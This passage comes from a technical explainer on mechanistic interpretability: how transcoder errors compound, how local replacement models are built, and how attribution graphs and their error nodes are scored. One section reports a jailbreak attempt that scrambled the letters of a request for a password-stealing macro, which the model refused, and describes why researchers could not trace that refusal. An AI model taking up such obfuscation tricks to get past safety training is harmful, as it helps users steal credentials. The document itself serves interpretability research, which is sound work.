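| 10–11 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| 7–11 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| 3–11 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| 0–11 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five layers barely lowered accuracy, while replacing all 12 lowered it by 8 to 12 percentage points. Reconstruction error does not explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the best kind of CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. The worst-reconstructed layers were therefore among the last five, and much of the drop in accuracy came from replacing earlier layers as well.

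One reason is that early errors pass through more layers and compound. Another is that the model classifies using only the class token, so an error in a patch token matters only if attention later moves it there. No attention follows the last MLP, so its patch errors can't affect the classification. In a language model, the last MLP writes directly to the vector that produces the logits, so late layers may be harder to replace there than this experiment suggests.

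The experiments on separate token types support this explanation. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs at all 12 layers for only the class token, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 80.46% with per-layer transcoders and 80.86% with CLTs, both close to the original 80.42%. Replacing only the patch tokens reduced accuracy almost as much as replacing all tokens. Replacing only the class token is an easy test because the original MLPs still process every patch.

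Small differences in reconstruction error also came with large differences in accuracy when errors could accumulate. For ViT-B/16, a version with smaller patches, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained CLTs with three rules for deciding which features are active. On ImageNet-100, these CLTs left 5.0%, 5.5% and 9.2% of the variance unexplained on average. Replacing every MLP for all tokens lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.4 and 13.6 points respectively. The worst CLT had less than twice the unexplained variance of the best but lost about 11 times as much accuracy. The rules differ in other ways, so the larger loss may not come from reconstruction error alone.

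### Errors in cross-layer transcoders

In a CLT, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ also draws on features from earlier layers, so the recursion becomes

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \Delta A_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\bigl(\tilde a^{\ell'} - a^{\ell'}\bigr) - e_\ell .$$

Features that write directly to every later layer can reduce errors or make them worse. A reconstruction at layer 15 that relies on features read at layer 2 avoids the drift that builds up between those layers. But if drift activates the wrong feature at layer 2, that feature adds an error directly to every later layer, and these errors may reinforce one another.

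Experiments comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders have had mixed results. CLTs did better on the 18-layer language model of Ameisen and colleagues. In the vision experiments, CLTs were slightly worse on all three datasets when replacing every layer for all tokens, but slightly better on all three when replacing only layers 7 to 11.

The difference between those ranges may come from the test. When researchers replace only layers 7 to 11, a CLT's reconstructions can still use features from layers 0 to 6, which read the original stream. A per-layer transcoder has no such access to clean inputs. The CLT loses this advantage when researchers replace every layer. The differences in accuracy are mostly under three points, so they don't show which design is better.

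Cross-layer decoders also shorten the paths between features. For the 18-layer model, Shi and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 in graphs from the CLT and 3.7 in graphs from per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths make the graphs easier to read, but errors in the residual stream still pass through every layer.

### Finding where the gap comes from

Researchers can diagnose a failing replacement by replacing more layers in stages and checking which terms of the recursion are active at each stage. They should use the same texts throughout and measure both the KL divergence from the original model and the size of the gap in the residual stream.

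The procedure first replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. This step measures the effect of the error that each replacement introduces. A layer that does badly here needs a better transcoder before anything else.

Researchers then replace growing ranges of layers, once from the top down and once from the bottom up. In the top-down series, they replace the last layer, then the last two, and so on. If adding layer 6 to the range degrades the model's output far more than replacing layer 6 alone, the transcoders above it are responding badly to its error. In the bottom-up series, the original upper layers process the errors from the replaced lower layers, so transcoders in the upper layers cannot cause a large degradation.

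The final stage replaces every layer and compares transcoders that read the original stream with transcoders that read the replacement's own. Bushnaq and colleagues call these the clean-input and error-propagating protocols. Researchers can also hold the attention outputs at their original values, which gives three versions:

| Transcoders read | Attention outputs | Sources of the final gap |
|---|---|---|
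| Original stream | Held at original values | Fresh errors only |
| Original stream | Recomputed | Fresh errors and changes in attention |
| Replacement's stream | Recomputed | Fresh errors, changes in attention and changes in transcoder output |

For per-layer transcoders, the gap in the top row is exactly $-\sum_\ell e_\ell$, which researchers can calculate from one run of the original model. Dividing $\|\sum_\ell e_\ell\|^2$ by $\sum_\ell \|e_\ell\|^2$ shows whether the errors align. The ratio is 1 if the errors are perpendicular to each other, and 17 if 17 errors of equal length point the same way. If the ratio is near 1 but the gap in the bottom row is large, that would indicate that the problem is amplification.

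Replacing only some layers can also reveal transcoders whose errors cancel. Suppose two layers should write $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the output depends only on their sum. If one transcoder writes $y_1 + c$ and the other writes $y_2 - c$, replacing both layers gives the correct output, but replacing only one leaves an error of $c$ or $-c$ in the sum. So if replacing some layers gives worse results than replacing all of them, errors may be cancelling in the full replacement model, even if it scores well.

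### Larger dictionaries

The most direct remedy is to reduce the fresh errors. Larger dictionaries do this, as the CLT results showed, but with diminishing returns. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for the fraction of variance unexplained at dictionary size $n$:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

The curve gives an error of about 0.31 for 16,000 features and 0.22 for a million, so a dictionary more than 60 times larger removes less than a third of the error. The constant 0.186 is an extrapolation to infinite size and may not be a true limit. The curve is also for SAEs on the residual stream, and transcoders may behave differently. Still, larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to stop errors from compounding, especially if later layers amplify the remaining error.

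### Training on the network's output

Another remedy is to change the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes reconstruction error in each layer, including errors in directions that have no effect on the prediction. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions with the SAE inserted. They found that these SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than standard SAEs, with fewer features in total and fewer active on each input, and with no loss of interpretability.

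When Bushnaq and colleagues applied this objective to transcoders for several layers at once, they found a serious cost. They trained some sets of transcoders on the original stream and others on the replacement's own stream, always minimizing the KL divergence of the output. Each set did well in the conditions it was trained for:

| Training condition | Loss increase when tested in the same condition (best) | Loss increase when tested in the other condition |
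|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Replacement's stream | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |

The original model's loss was 2.71, so the worst of these increases more than doubled it. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs showed the same pattern. Transcoders that had learned the MLPs' real input-output functions would have done about equally well in both conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on the replacement model's residual stream had learned to compensate for earlier transcoders' errors.

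Compensation can help the replacement predict text, but it is a problem for researchers who want to trace the original network's computation, because some features may exist to cancel errors that the original never makes. An explanation built from those features would include steps that the original doesn't perform.

Output training may also make the features less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and matched each feature with its most similar counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.81 with ordinary training and 0.44 with output training for per-layer transcoders, and 0.61 and 0.35 for CLTs. Shi and colleagues note the same instability in Braun and colleagues' purely output-trained SAEs, but not in a variant also trained to reproduce activations in later layers. Bushnaq and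 colleagues are unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, since a network may have several equally good decompositions.

Their interpretability results were also less favourable than those of Braun and colleagues. A language model was given a set of texts and had to pick out the one that did not activate a feature. It did worse on output-trained transcoders than on the components from Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, but about as well on ordinary transcoders. Researchers inserted the earlier SAEs at one place at a time, so those SAEs were much less able to compensate for one another, which may explain the disagreement.

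### Training layers to work in any combination

A more promising approach is to require good outputs from models that mix original and replaced layers. Hu, Ward and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for reasoning (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026). Their transcoders approximate only the change that fine-tuning made to each MLP. At each of the 28 layers, the replacement adds a transcoder's output to the output of the MLP as it was before fine-tuning.

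Hu and colleagues trained all 28 transcoders together on output KL divergence, residual stream error and a "bridging" loss. To compute the bridging loss, they ran the original model up to some layer and the replacement from there on, or the reverse, and penalized the KL divergence of the output. There are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to mix original and replaced layers, and the bridging loss covers only those that switch once between the two.

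The resulting replacement disagreed with the target model's top token on 9.2% to 13.6% of tokens. The old MLPs with no transcoders disagreed on 28.5%. We can't compare these rates with the 50% match for the 18-layer model because these tokens come from the model's own ordinary output. The replacement also remained coherent over responses thousands of tokens long.

Hu and colleagues then replaced only the first few layers, the last few or a single one. Every partial replacement had a lower KL divergence than the full one, and the divergence fell steadily as they restored more original layers. They found no sign that later transcoders depended on the errors of earlier ones. When they left out the bridging loss, partial replacement became much worse even though the residual-stream error remained low, so a low error there is not enough to show that the layers work independently.

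This is the best evidence that training can control how errors compound across many layers, but the problem was easier than replacing whole MLPs. The original MLPs still do most of the computation, and the transcoders need only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on average, compared with 20 to 200 for typical full replacements. The results may not hold for a replacement with no original MLPs.

### Fine-tuning after replacement and decomposing the weights

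Researchers can also build the substitutes separately and then adjust them together. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with products of two sparse matrices. The factorization alone gave a cross-entropy loss of 3.90 because small errors accumulated across layers. They then adjusted the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens, without adding new ones, and the loss fell to 3.44.

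Their fine-tuning minimized the error in predicting the text, with no term comparing the replacement with the original model. A lower loss therefore does not show that the replacement moved closer to GPT-2's own computation, and some of the improvement could come from compensation. Yan and colleagues measured the quality of their circuits relative to the replacement, so those tests can't detect compensation either.

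Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices into many simple components that sum to the original weights, instead of using a separate approximating network. They learn which components matter for each input. During training, they repeatedly remove random or deliberately harmful combinations of the components that should not matter. The loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 whether they replaced one layer, fed every layer the original stream or let errors propagate.

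We would expect this stability from components that belong to the original computation. But the loss was higher than the best output-trained transcoders achieved in their own training conditions. Evidence for the method from outside the team that developed it is weaker. Yan and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, could not get the standard version of this one to match the other methods' accuracy when replacing a single GPT-2 matrix.

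## Making the replacement exact on one prompt

Training can limit how errors compound across layers, but none of the training methods makes a full replacement match the original network. On a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by building a local replacement model. They run the original network, record each MLP's output at each token, and add back the difference between that output and the transcoder's.

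### The three changes

Researchers first run the original network once on the chosen prompt and store the input and output of the MLP at every layer and token, the attention pattern of every head, and every normalization denominator. They then change the network in three steps.

They first replace every MLP with its transcoder, exactly as in the global replacement model.

They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. Each head still reads the residual stream and moves information between tokens, but it uses the stored attention weights even if the stream changes. Normalization likewise divides by the stored denominator. Some kinds of normalization also subtract the vector's mean before dividing. Mazur and colleagues leave that step unfrozen in their image generator because it is already linear.

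Finally, they add an error term at every layer and token. This term is the fresh error $e_\ell$ from the recursion for the gap, stored as a constant vector. It equals the true output minus the full reconstruction, which with a CLT includes what features from earlier layers write to layer $\ell$. Hanna and Ameisen reverse the subtraction in one passage, but adding that version would double the error.

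A 20-token prompt in the 18-layer research model needs 340 error terms, one for each of the 17 MLPs at each token. At the largest CLT's average of 88 active features per token, the same prompt would have about 1,760 active features.

At each position, language models of this kind read only the tokens up to that point, so when researchers add a word to the end of the prompt, they need new error terms and attention weights only for the added tokens. Changing a word in the middle can make the stored values wrong for that position and every later one.

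### Why the activations and outputs match

Ameisen and colleagues state that the activations and logits of the local replacement model match the original's exactly. The proof is an induction over layers. Let a bar mark values in the local replacement model, and let $\mathrm{Attn}^*_\ell$ be attention with the stored patterns and denominators. On the chosen prompt, each layer computes

$$\bar h'_\ell = \bar h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^*_\ell(\bar h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \bar h_\ell = \bar h'_\ell + T_\ell(\bar h'_\ell) + e_\ell .$$

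Both networks start from the same token embeddings, so $\bar h_0 = h_0$ at every token.

Now suppose the two streams match at every token when they enter layer $\ell$, so that $\bar h_{\ell-1} = h_{\ell-1}$. The attention heads read the same vectors as in the original and combine them with the original's weights, so their output is the same. This gives $\bar h'_\ell = h'_\ell$. The transcoder therefore reads exactly the input on which researchers measured its error, and the two transcoder terms cancel:

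$$\bar h_\ell = h'_\ell + T_\ell(h'_\ell) + \bigl[\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) - T_\ell(h'_\ell)\bigr] = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) = h_\ell .$$

The residual streams of the two networks match when they leave layer $\ell$, so they match when they enter the next layer, and so on through the last layer. The final vector is the same in both networks, so the logits are too.

For a CLT, the induction must also cover feature activations, because the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ uses features from earlier layers. Those features read streams that already match, so their activations match too.

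The recursion for the gap leads to the same result more quickly. Adding the error terms cancels $-e_\ell$ and leaves

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \Delta A_\ell + \Delta T_\ell .$$

The gap starts at zero, so attention and the transcoders have no difference to respond to, and every later gap is zero.

The error terms are enough to make the outputs match on the prompt, so this proof does not need freezing. If the heads recomputed their patterns, they would get the same ones, because the residual stream matches the original model's. Freezing instead makes the interactions between features linear.

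On a computer, the match holds only up to rounding error. Mazur and colleagues also store a small attention error for each of the text and image streams, because attention output recomputed from stored probabilities differs slightly from the output of the original run.

### An empty dictionary also matches exactly

The proof assumes only that the transcoder always gives the same output for the same input. It holds regardless of the transcoder's training, how many features it has, or whether those features mean anything.

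In the extreme case, the dictionary has no features, so $T_\ell(h) = 0$ for every input and each error term equals the MLP's entire output. The local replacement model still reproduces every residual-stream value and every logit. But its attribution graph contains only tokens, error nodes and outputs, and no edge leads into an error node. The graph could show, for example, that the MLP at layer 9 raised the score of some word, but not what in the MLP's input caused this.

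At the opposite extreme, researchers can use the MLP's own neurons as the dictionary in place of transcoder features, and Ameisen and colleagues note that the same steps still work. Keeping every neuron makes all the error terms zero, but the graph may then have thousands of active nodes per token, many of them hard to interpret.

A useful dictionary lies between these two, with few active features and small errors. All three match the original model's outputs on the chosen prompt, so an exact match is not evidence that a dictionary is good. If the logits differ by more than rounding error, however, the code or the stored values contain a mistake.

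Researchers need evidence other than the exact match to judge the dictionary. They can measure the size of the error terms, score how much of the graph runs through error nodes, or change something in the network and check whether the local model still behaves like the original.

### A one-token example with two layers

A small invented network shows how a local replacement model can be exact at one input and wrong at others. It has one token, a residual stream with a single number and no attention or normalization. The input is $x$, and each MLP adds its output to the stream:

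$$\mathrm{MLP}_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}_2(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1.5).$$

The transcoder for the first layer has one feature and misses the small second term. The transcoder for the second layer has the right threshold but writes 10% too little:

$$T_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad T_2(h) = 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1.5).$$

At $x=1$, the original's first MLP writes 1.1, which brings the stream to 2.1. The second MLP writes 0.6, and the output is 2.7.

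In the global replacement model, the first transcoder writes 1, so the stream is 2 instead of 2.1. The second transcoder writes $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the model's output is 2.45. The second transcoder's contribution is 0.15 too low, with 0.06 coming from its own error and 0.09 from its input being 0.1 short.

To build the local replacement model, researchers measure both transcoders' errors on the original model's stream. The first error is $1.1 - 1 = 0.1$. The second transcoder outputs 0.54 for the true input of 2.1, so its error is $0.6 - 0.54 = 0.06$. With both errors added, the stream after the first layer is 2.1 and the output is $2.1 + 0.54 + 0.06 = 2.7$, as in the original model.

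The second error must come from the original model's stream. Measuring it in the global model's run would give $0.6 - 0.45 = 0.15$. Adding both this and the first error would give an incorrect output of 2.79, because the first correction already repairs the second layer's input.

The table shows what happens when researchers hold the errors measured at $x=1$ fixed and change the input. The last column gives the slope at $x=1$, which is how fast the output changes with the input.

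| Version | Output at $x=0.4$ | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=2$ | Slope at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Global replacement | 0.8 | 2.45 | 6.25 | 3.8 |
| Local replacement, errors 0.1 and 0.06 | 0.96 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Local replacement, empty dictionary, errors 1.1 and 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1 |

At $x=2$, the local version is closer than the global one but still 0.6 too low. The correct errors at this input are 0.3 and 0.28, much larger than the stored ones.

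At $x=0.4$, the global replacement model gets the output exactly right. Both transcoders are exact there, because the term that the first one misses is zero and the second MLP is inactive. The local model does worse because it still adds the corrections of 0.1 and 0.06 that it needed at $x=1$. In this network, the local model is closer to the original output than the global one for inputs above about 0.79 and further away for inputs below that.

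The empty dictionary is exact at $x=1$ but far off at both other inputs. It has no features that could respond to the change in input, so its output rises only as fast as the input.

### Why freezing turns a feature's input into a sum

Researchers can divide each feature's input among its causes only if each cause adds an amount that does not depend on the others. Attention patterns and normalization denominators both prevent this in the original network.

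Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two vectors from different sources, $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Normalization divides the stream by its length, 5, so a feature that reads the first coordinate gets 0.6. Without the second source, the length would be 3 and the feature would read 1. The second source therefore lowers the reading by 0.4, even though its first coordinate is zero.

If researchers hold the denominator at 5, the first source contributes exactly 0.6 and the second exactly 0. This makes the split clear, but the frozen version doesn't capture the rise to 1 that removing the second source would cause. Freezing attention has a similar drawback, since the graph no longer shows why a head attended to one token and not another.

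With these quantities held constant, each attention head applies fixed matrices to the streams at earlier tokens. The stream that a feature reads is then a sum of separate vectors, one from each token embedding, error term and active feature that came before it. The feature's encoder takes a dot product with that sum, which splits into one number per source. So the feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is

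$$\mathrm{pre}_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t} + \text{constant},$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge from source $s$ to target $t$. The constant collects the bias terms, if the dictionary has any.

In the one-token example, the second layer's feature has a bias of $-1.5$. At $x=1$ its incoming edges are 1 from the input, 1 from the first layer's feature and 0.1 from the first error term. These add up to 2.1, so adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 0.6. In the graph, the output of 2.7 is likewise the sum of 1 from the input, 1 from the first feature, 0.54 from the second feature, and 0.1 and 0.06 from the two error nodes.

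Ameisen and colleagues describe the local replacement model as a very large fully connected network that spans all the tokens, with the feature thresholds as its only nonlinearity. Mazur and colleagues accordingly describe the interactions between features as linear only while the set of active features stays fixed.

### The edge formula

Let the source feature $s$ be at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$ with activation $a_s$, and let the target feature $t$ be at a later layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. For a CLT, the edge that Ameisen and colleagues define is

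$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \bigl(W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}\bigr)^{\top} J_{(c_s,\ell)\to(c_t,\ell_t)}\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell} .$$

The decoder vector $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J$ maps that vector through the frozen network to the target's position and layer, and the encoder vector $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ determines how strongly the target responds to the result. The sum covers the several layers at which a CLT feature can write before the target reads the stream. With a per-layer transcoder, only the term $\ell = \ell_s$ remains. An edge from a token or an error node has the same form, with the embedding or the error vector replacing the decoder vectors and the activation.

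The matrix $J$ is a sum over all paths from the source to the target:

$$J = \sum_p \pi_p .$$

At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head. Passing through a head multiplies the vector by the head's fixed matrix, its frozen attention weight, and the frozen normalization factor. The matrix $\pi_p$ is the product of these factors along the path. If source and target are at the same position and the vector never leaves the residual stream, $J$ contributes only the dot product of decoder and encoder from the simple transcoder formula.

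Suppose a feature with an activation of 4 affects a feature at a later token through two attention heads. The first head has an attention weight of 0.5, and the product of encoder, head matrix and decoder is 0.6, so this path contributes $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The second head has a weight of 0.1 and a product of $-0.5$, so it contributes $-0.2$. The edge between the two features is the sum, 1.0.

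Edges like this appear in a case study by Ameisen and colleagues, where the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Digital" connect to features at the final position that promote an answer with a D in the right place. The two groups of features are at different tokens, so the edges between them run through attention heads. The "Digital" features also have a direct edge to the output, which represents the part of their effect that passes through attention without reaching another feature first.

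Listing all the paths would be impractical. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a vector can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer, so crossing ten layers allows about 138 billion (13^10) sequences, before counting the choice of tokens. Researchers instead start from the target's encoder vector and run one backward pass through the network, using the method that normally computes gradients in training. At each earlier layer and token, the pass gives a vector that combines every path to the target. The dot product of this vector with a source's output is the weight of that source's edge.

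During the backward pass, researchers block gradients through the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. The block on the MLP outputs keeps direct effects separate from indirect ones. In the one-token example, the input affects the second feature both directly and through the first feature. If gradients could flow through the first feature, the input's edge to the second feature would be 2 instead of 1. The first feature would still have an edge of 1, so the edges into the second feature would add up to 3.1 instead of 2.1. With the block, the indirect effect appears in the graph as a path of two edges.

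One pass gives all the edges into a single target, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of active features. Earlier work on circuits of SAE features mostly either removed each feature in turn, which takes one run of the network per feature, or estimated effects with gradients. The edge values are exact only for the local replacement model with its frozen values. The original network may respond differently if the source feature changes.

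### The comparison with a Taylor approximation

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that closely matches a complicated function near a chosen point but becomes less accurate further away. Here the chosen point is the prompt.

The local replacement model resembles a first-order Taylor approximation in being built around one point, but it is guaranteed to match only the function's value there, whereas the Taylor approximation also matches the slope. In the one-token example, the original has a slope of 4.4 at $x=1$ and the local version has a slope of 3.8, so for small movements the local version's error is 0.6 times the distance moved. The Taylor approximation, a straight line with a slope of 4.4, has no error until $x$ falls to about 0.73 and the second MLP becomes inactive.

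The stored errors are constants, so they can't correct the slope. In the example, the local version has the same slope as the global one. In a transformer, the slope also leaves out any change that would have come through attention patterns or normalization. The Jacobian comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that the error in the slope can be large in real models.

Further from the chosen point, the local replacement model can be more accurate than the Taylor line. At $x=0.4$ the correct output is 0.8, the local replacement model gives 0.96, and the Taylor line gives 0.06. The second transcoder has a threshold like the original MLP's, so its feature becomes inactive when the input falls far enough. This helps only if the transcoder has learned the MLP's threshold correctly.

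The graph itself has no such response, because its edges describe the features that were active on the prompt. Scaling the edges down to $x=0.4$ while keeping the second feature's contribution linear would give a predicted output of 0.42. The local replacement model and its attribution graph therefore agree on the prompt but can predict different outputs for a large change.

### How current tools build it

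Hanna and Ameisen describe the procedure in an appendix to their study of planning in Qwen-3 models. Their per-layer transcoders have 163,840 features each and read the MLP's input after normalization. They add the transcoders and error terms together, then "detach" the attention patterns and normalization denominators, which means the software uses their values as usual but treats them as constants when computing gradients. They also detach the feature activations, so that each edge includes only direct effects.

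An edge into an output token has no encoder vector, so Hanna and Ameisen start from the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes effects that raise every token's score equally, which don't change any probability.

Researchers don't have to write their own code to compute the edges and draw the graph for a prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) does both. Its `ReplacementModel` object holds a language model and a set of transcoders. Despite its name, the object isn't only the global replacement model, since researchers also use it to compute graphs with error terms and to change features in the original network.

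When a researcher enters a prompt, the library selects the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or it has ten. It then computes the direct effects among tokens, features, error nodes and these outputs. The researcher can also trace a different quantity, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, which helps explain why a model preferred one answer to another.

The transcoders are often much larger than the language model, so the library keeps their decoder weights on disk until it needs them. This let Hanna and colleagues trace models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

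The *circuit-tracer* library now covers larger models. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The Gemma 3 models need a second version of the underlying code, which is slower and still experimental. The page is for version 0.5.0, which a developer published from a separate copy of the original project.

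Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring features, reports that the library also accepts Top-K transcoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. The exactness proof covers these too. A feature's pre-activation is still the sum of its incoming edges, but whether the feature is active also depends on how strong the other features are, which those edges don't show.

Long prompts can have more active features than fit in memory, so Hanna and Ameisen trace edges into only the 7,500 most influential features. The library finds them by starting from the outputs and repeatedly updating its estimate of which earlier features matter most. Tracing one prompt took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

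If a graph leaves out some of a feature's sources, the remaining edges no longer add up to the feature's pre-activation, even though the local replacement model still matches the original model on the prompt.

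## Reading error nodes and judging what a graph leaves unexplained

A local replacement model matches the original network on its prompt no matter how poor the dictionary is. Researchers therefore have to judge an attribution graph by how much of the output it traces back to the prompt and how much it traces only to error nodes.

### How an error node behaves in a graph

Each error node represents one MLP at one token position. Like a feature, it can activate or suppress later features, or change an output token's score directly.

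An error node has no incoming edges because researchers enter the error as a constant. The error still depends on the prompt, since the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder misses varies with the MLP's input. In the one-token example, the first error would have been 0.3 instead of 0.1 if the input had been 2. But no feature in the dictionary describes this dependence, so researchers have nothing to connect the error to.

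Error nodes also have no labels. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but an error vector is specific to one prompt, so there are no other texts to compare. They can still see where the error arose and what it affects. Suppose the error node for layer 9 at a person's surname strongly activates a later feature for basketball. This locates a gap in the dictionary and suggests that the missing part relates to sport, but it does not show what in its input the MLP responded to.

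A researcher who traces a path backwards from the output has to stop at an error node. Error nodes can also make prompt tokens look less important than they are, because when a token affects the output through a step that the transcoder missed, the graph shows the effect as coming from the error node.

### A refusal that researchers could not trace

Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt on which error nodes hid nearly all of the model's computation. The prompt was an attempted jailbreak, a request written to get around a model's safety training. The user scrambled the letters and scattered capitals through the words of a request for an office macro that would find and steal passwords, and the model refused.

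The graph contained refusal-related features at the first tokens of the model's reply. But almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features to their origin. The model might have recognized the word for passwords, the request for a macro, or only the strange spelling, and the researchers could not tell which from the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that the prompt is very unlike typical text, so the CLT was likely to reconstruct the MLPs badly there. If that explanation is right, it is a practical problem for research on misuse, because jailbreaks are often deliberately unusual. But a single prompt doesn't show how often this happens. On their other case-study prompts, they found interpretable mechanisms despite the error nodes.

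### Measuring influence along every path

To judge how much a graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence between nodes over all paths. Direct edges alone can miss this dependence, because an error node with no edge to the output may still supply most of the input to a feature that has one.

They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their sum. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, so the shares for any feature or output add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ holds the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, and $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths. The influence matrix is the sum of them all:

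$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because every edge leads forward through the network. Researchers average the rows of $B$ that belong to output tokens, weighting each row by its token's probability. The average's entry for node $s$, $I_s$, is that node's influence on the output.

A random walk gives the same numbers and is easier to picture. The walk starts at an output token and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. It continues through features until it reaches a prompt token or an error node, which have no inputs. The influence of a node is the probability that the walk passes through it.

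Taking absolute values hides the fact that large positive and negative inputs can cancel. Suppose a feature receives $+5$ from a token and $-4$ from an error node, for a net input of $+1$. With absolute values, the error node accounts for 44% of the input. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, in which case the error node would account for none of it. Researchers comparing two graphs need to use the same rule for both.

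### The replacement score and the completeness score

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores based on these influences. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them, the replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths that run from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In symbols,

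$$R = \sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} I_s, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t} .$$

The sums in $C$ run over features and outputs. The weight $w_t$ is the node's influence if $t$ is a feature, or its share of the probability if $t$ is an output token. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes.

A graph with one prompt token, one feature $F$ and one output shows how the scores differ. The table gives the share of each node's input that comes from each source.

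| Node | From the token | From $F$ | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 0.7 | none | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The token reaches the output directly with a strength of 0.1 and through $F$ with a strength of $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. The replacement score is therefore 0.66. The other 0.34 comes from error nodes, 0.1 directly and 0.24 through $F$.

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and takes 90% of its input from known sources. Feature $F$ has a weight of 0.8 and takes 70% from known sources:

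$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.46}{1.8} \approx 0.81 .$$

The scores differ because completeness measures only each node's immediate inputs. It counts the edge from $F$ to the output as fully explained, even though 30% of what activates $F$ is unknown. The replacement score counts a path only if it traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

The random walk links the two scores exactly. Let $K$ be the average number of edges a walk crosses before it ends, which equals the sum of the weights $w_t$. Each walk meets at most one error node, and it does so with probability $1-R$, so

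$$C = 1 - \frac{1-R}{K} .$$

In the small graph, $K$ is 1.8 and $1 - 0.34/1.8$ again gives 0.81. The formula shows that completeness rises with path length when the replacement score stays the same. Suppose the features form a single chain and every node in it takes 20% of its input from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8 whatever the chain's length, but the replacement score falls from 0.64 when the path from token to output has two edges to 0.41 when it has four. The replacement score is therefore the better first check of whether a graph reaches back to the prompt.

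Neither score necessarily falls to zero when the dictionary explains nothing. In the one-token example, the replacement score is about 0.93 with the two imperfect transcoders and 0.37 with the empty dictionary, because the input directly contributes 1 of the output's 2.7. In a transformer, tokens can also reach the output through the residual stream and attention heads without passing through any feature, so a low but positive score may not reflect anything about the dictionary.

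Neither score measures how well the global replacement model runs, because both come from the local one, where errors can't compound.

### Scores of published graphs

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that their 18-layer research model completes with "telephone". They compare a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. The last column applies the formula above to their rounded scores.

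| Dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score | Implied average walk, in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
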